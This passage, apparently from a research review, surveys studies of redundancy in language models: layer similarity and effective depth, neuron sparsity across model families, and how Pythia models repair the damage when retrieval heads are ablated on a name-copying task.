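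Differences in architecture also confound comparisons across model sizes. According to *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026), similar layers are close together in some model families and spread across the whole depth in others. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports that early layers were harder to remove from a model that normalizes the state after adding each block's output than from one that normalizes each block's input, which is the usual arrangement. Comparing a small model from one family with a large model from another therefore provides little evidence about the effect of size.

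### What deeper models do with their extra layers

A deeper model could use its extra layers for new steps of computation or spread the same steps over more layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) looks for evidence of either in Llama and Qwen models.

In Llama 3.1 70B, layers in the second half changed the residual stream much less than those in the first half, apart from the last few. Skipping one of these later layers had little effect on what the layers above it wrote and almost none on the predictions for later tokens, but it affected the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The later layers therefore still seem to be needed, with each adjusting the same prediction independently of the others.

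Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with one map for every pair of layers. The predictions were best for layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway up both models. They conclude that the larger model mostly spreads the smaller one's computation over more layers. However, the pattern shows only which layers match best, so the larger model could still do something new in the part of its states that the maps fail to predict.

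If larger models stretch the computation over more layers, the number of carried copies could grow even if their share of the states does not. Qwen 2.5 1.5B has 28 layers and the 14B model has 48, so a feature that lasts for a quarter of the depth would occupy 7 states above one token in the smaller model and 12 in the larger one. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly reports that the share of layers a model effectively uses stays roughly constant as models grow, and that harder tasks don't increase it.

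*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) measured the angle by which each layer turns the hidden state. In Pythia models of every depth, the first and last layers turn it by a large angle. Each middle layer turns it by a smaller angle in deeper models, roughly in inverse proportion to depth. In Pythia-410M, this description fits 99.6% of tokens. The rest, whose states barely change in the middle layers, are mostly the first tokens of documents, which are also the usual attention sinks.

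Small turns could mean that the layers follow one smooth path in finer steps, or that each layer makes its own rough estimate of the same thing and the errors average out. Liu and colleagues favor averaging, because the vectors that neighboring layers add point in largely unrelated directions. If ℓ layers make independent errors with variance σ², their average has variance σ²/ℓ, so doubling the number of layers halves the variance.

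They also fitted a formula to about 200 training runs from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which varied depth, width and the amount of data:

loss = a / width^0.98 + b / depth^1.2 + c / tokens^0.30 + constant

This is useful because it separates depth from width and data, which usually grow together. The depth exponent, with an uncertainty of 0.3, is compatible with the value of 1 that averaging predicts. That doesn't prove averaging is the cause, because Liu and colleagues also found an exponent near 1 early in training in toy models that learned a smooth path, although it later rose to about 3.

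Layers that average out one another's errors are weakly redundant. They all contribute to the same result, but removing any one of them makes it less accurate.

### Similarity that depth alone produces

States become more similar in deeper models even if every layer writes something entirely new. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, worked out how much of the similarity this accounts for. They compared layers with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score that is 1 if two layers arrange the same texts in the same pattern, apart from rotation and scale, and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. If ρ(k) is the average score for layers k apart, the effective depth of a model with L layers is

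D_eff = L / [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k)], summed over k from 1 to L − 1

It is L if all layers are unrelated and 1 if they are all the same. Now suppose that every layer makes an addition of the same size, unrelated to all the others. The state after layer 2 contains two additions, and the state after layer 4 contains those two and two more. In general, the CKA score between layers i and j, with i the lower one, is i/j. Inserting this into the formula gives

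D_eff = 2L / (L + 1)

For a model with two layers, the score is ½ and the effective depth is 2 / (1 + 2 · ½ · ½) = 4/3. The effective depth stays below 2 however many layers the model has, so it is 8% of the actual depth for 24 layers but only 3% for 64, even though no layer in either model repeats another. A lower ratio in a larger model is therefore not evidence that a larger share of its layers is redundant.

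Gahtan and colleagues instead used 10,000 passages of text to measure how far real models fall short of this reference value. A larger shortfall means more similarity beyond what depth alone produces.

| Family | Sizes | Shortfall, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B | 28.2%, 27.2%, 23.8%, 22.7%, 26.2% |
| OLMo-2 | 1B, 7B, 13B | 40.5%, 40.6%, 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B, 2B, 4B, 9B, 27B | 43.7%, 43.7%, 43.9%, 40.6%, 31.8% |

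The shortfall does not grow with model size in any of the three families, and differences between families are mostly larger than those between sizes. Correlated additions explain most of the shortfall. One of the 16 models, Gemma 3 12B, was above the reference value, but it fell below once Gahtan and colleagues corrected for some tokens having much longer states than others.

Networks with random weights had almost the same ratio of effective to actual depth as trained ones, differing by at most 0.018, so most of the similarity comes from the architecture. This may help explain why Lawson and colleagues, who trained one autoencoder on all layers, found adjacent states more similar in larger Pythia models.

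CKA also ignores rotation, so it would not detect a layer that rotates all features to new directions. It measures the overall similarity of the states, so information about a particular name could appear in them or disappear without changing the score much.

### Fewer neurons in proportion, more in total

Early studies suggested that neurons are highly redundant. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, found that they could discard 85% of the neurons in BERT and 92% of those in XLNet, a similar model, without lowering average accuracy on a set of language tasks. By "neurons" they meant the individual numbers in the states. BERT has 768 of these at each of 13 levels (the embeddings and 12 layers), or 9,984 in total.

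Dalvi and colleagues grouped neurons whose values rose and fell together over many words, kept one neuron from each group, and trained classifiers on the values of those neurons. For the 85% figure, two neurons in a group could have a correlation of only 0.3, so many of the discarded neurons were far from exact copies. The classifiers needed few neurons, but BERT itself might need many more to process a text. Both models were the small "base" versions, so the study doesn't show whether redundancy changes with model size.

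*Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in some early layers of a 66-billion-parameter OPT model, more than 70% of the MLP neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text. These neurons are dispensable because they are unused, which is different from holding a second copy of information.

The best evidence on model size comes from a November 2026 study by inneratom-ai, which covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each token, the researchers set all but the most active MLP neurons to zero and found the smallest share they could keep without raising the loss by more than 2.9%. In Gemma 3, this share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it needed about 20 times as many.

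The share fell and the number rose in all four families of dense models, which use all their neurons for every token. The last column adjusts for the different range of sizes in each family:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise per doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 58% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 49% |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 35% |
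| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 18% |

So the direction is consistent, but the rate varies. Part of the rise may come from the test, because larger models usually have a lower loss, and 2.9% of a lower loss is a stricter limit. If a small model has a loss of 3 and a large one a loss of 2, the limits are 0.087 and 0.058.

The falling share also does not show that larger models contain more duplicates. A neuron that a model does not need on one token may be essential on another. The remaining neurons could duplicate one another, but this test cannot detect that because it never removes them.

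### Repair after equal damage

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tested whether larger models compensate better for a lost component. They used the Mary task in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and damaged the retrieval heads, which attend to the right name and copy it. They measured the answer margin, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the other name.

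They divided the effect of the damage into five quantities. The deficit D is how much the damaged heads' direct contribution to the margin falls, and the harm H is how much the margin itself falls. Three kinds of repair account for the difference. R is the release of suppression, which happens when copy suppression heads have less to suppress. B is the change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP blocks. N is the effect of the final normalization. Together they give an accounting identity:

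H = D − R − B − N

In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest retrieval heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair, of which release supplied 0.32, other components 0.51, and normalization 0.14. These three terms add up to the total repair in any model, but how much each contributes can change with model size.

Gupta and colleagues removed heads one after another from each model and estimated the change in its margin at the point where it had lost 0.5 logits of direct contribution. Removing the same number of heads from each model would have been an unfair comparison, because the ten strongest heads contribute 1.3 logits in one Pythia model and 3.7 in another. Pythia-410M compensated for the whole loss, and its margin rose by about 0.05 logits. Pythia-12B compensated for only about 0.12 logits, so its margin fell by 0.38.

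Part of the difference is that the smaller model has more suppression to release. In the intact Pythia-410M, the copy suppression heads lower the margin by about 1.1 logits, or 25% of its final value. In the intact Pythia-12B, they lower it by only 0.2 logits, or 5%.

A second experiment, on 2,000 new sentences and with deficits of about 0.8 logits, shows that suppression is not the whole explanation:

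| Model | Layers | Deficit D | Release R | Other components B | Normalization N | Harm H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 24 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 16 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 36 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

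Repair drops sharply between the 1.4B and 2.8B models. The three smallest models recover completely, while the three largest are left with 54% to 68% of the deficit. Release contributes substantially only at 410M. It is close to zero at 1B and 1.4B, where other components do nearly all the repair. The drop after 1.4B therefore comes from the response of these other components, which falls from 0.75 to 0.18.

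The larger models still have backup heads. When Gupta and colleagues fixed the outputs of the heads whose responses had helped most, so that these heads could not react to the damage, the harm increased by 0.15 logits in Pythia-410M, 0.84 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.30 in Pythia-12B. By this measure, the backups protect the 12B model about twice as much as the 410M model. The researchers suggest that responses in larger models are spread over more heads and partly cancel out. The helpful response came mainly from 34 heads at 12B, compared with nine at 410M and one at 1B. The researchers have not yet tested whether cancellation explains the decline.

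They also hypothesize that standing suppression shrinks with model size because smaller models may need it to correct an overshoot. Measured with the logit lens, the margin in the four smaller models rises above its final value in the middle of the network and then falls, while in the two largest it peaks at the end. But the 2.8B model overshoots too and still repairs little. The overshoot also disappears from the averages when the right name is compared with all other tokens instead of only the other name.

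Less drastic damage gave a similar overall trend. Storing the retrieval heads' weights as 4-bit integers, a common way to compress models, left 55% of the deficit as harm in Pythia-410M and 91% in Pythia-12B, though the share did not rise steadily across the sizes in between. In another test, Gupta and colleagues removed half of the heads that were not copy suppression heads. Repair declined with size when the removed half included many of the strongest retrieval heads, but showed no clear trend when the half was chosen at random.

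### Size, depth and training

The Pythia models were all trained on the same texts in the same order, so differences in training data cannot explain the loss of repair. But they were also all trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is roughly 730 tokens per parameter for the 410M model and 25 for the 12B model. Larger models might develop more effective repair if they were trained for longer.

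Depth is another possible cause. The 1B model has the fewest layers and recovers best, the two models with 24 layers come next, and the three with 32 or more recover worst. Harm follows the number of layers more closely than the number of parameters. Width fits less well, because the 1B model recovers better than the 410M model even though its states are twice as wide. Six models are too few to separate the effect of depth from that of the number of heads, which also jumps between 1.4B and 2.8B. Each size is a single training run, and the paper's error estimates cover only variation from the choice of sentences.

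The decline in standing suppression is less certain than the decline in total repair. Gupta and colleagues counted two copy suppression heads at every model size. If larger models spread suppression over more heads, leaving out the additional heads would explain some of the drop from 25% to 5%. Total repair would not change, because the response of those heads would be included in B instead of R.

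A second family, OPT, gives some support for the overall trend. The share of the deficit left after 4-bit compression rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion. But OPT and Pythia date from 2022 and 2023, and every test used the Mary task. Gupta and colleagues also found repair in Llama 3.1 8B, but a single model cannot show a trend. It is reasonably well established that net repair on this task is weaker in the larger models of two older families. The evidence does not show that size itself is the cause, or that the trend holds for factual recall or for current models.

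The neuron result is broader because it holds in four newer model families and does not depend on one task. The supposed growth in layer redundancy, however, mostly disappears after accounting for depth and family. Larger Llama 2 models tolerated the loss of a larger share of their layers, but only on some tests and after retraining.

That last result may still be consistent with the weaker repair in larger Pythia models. A multiple-choice test may not need many of a deep model's layers, so the model can lose them without repairing anything. The Mary task does need the retrieval heads, and Gupta and colleagues did not retrain the models after damaging them. A large model can therefore have more parts that a task does not need and still be worse at replacing the parts the task does need.
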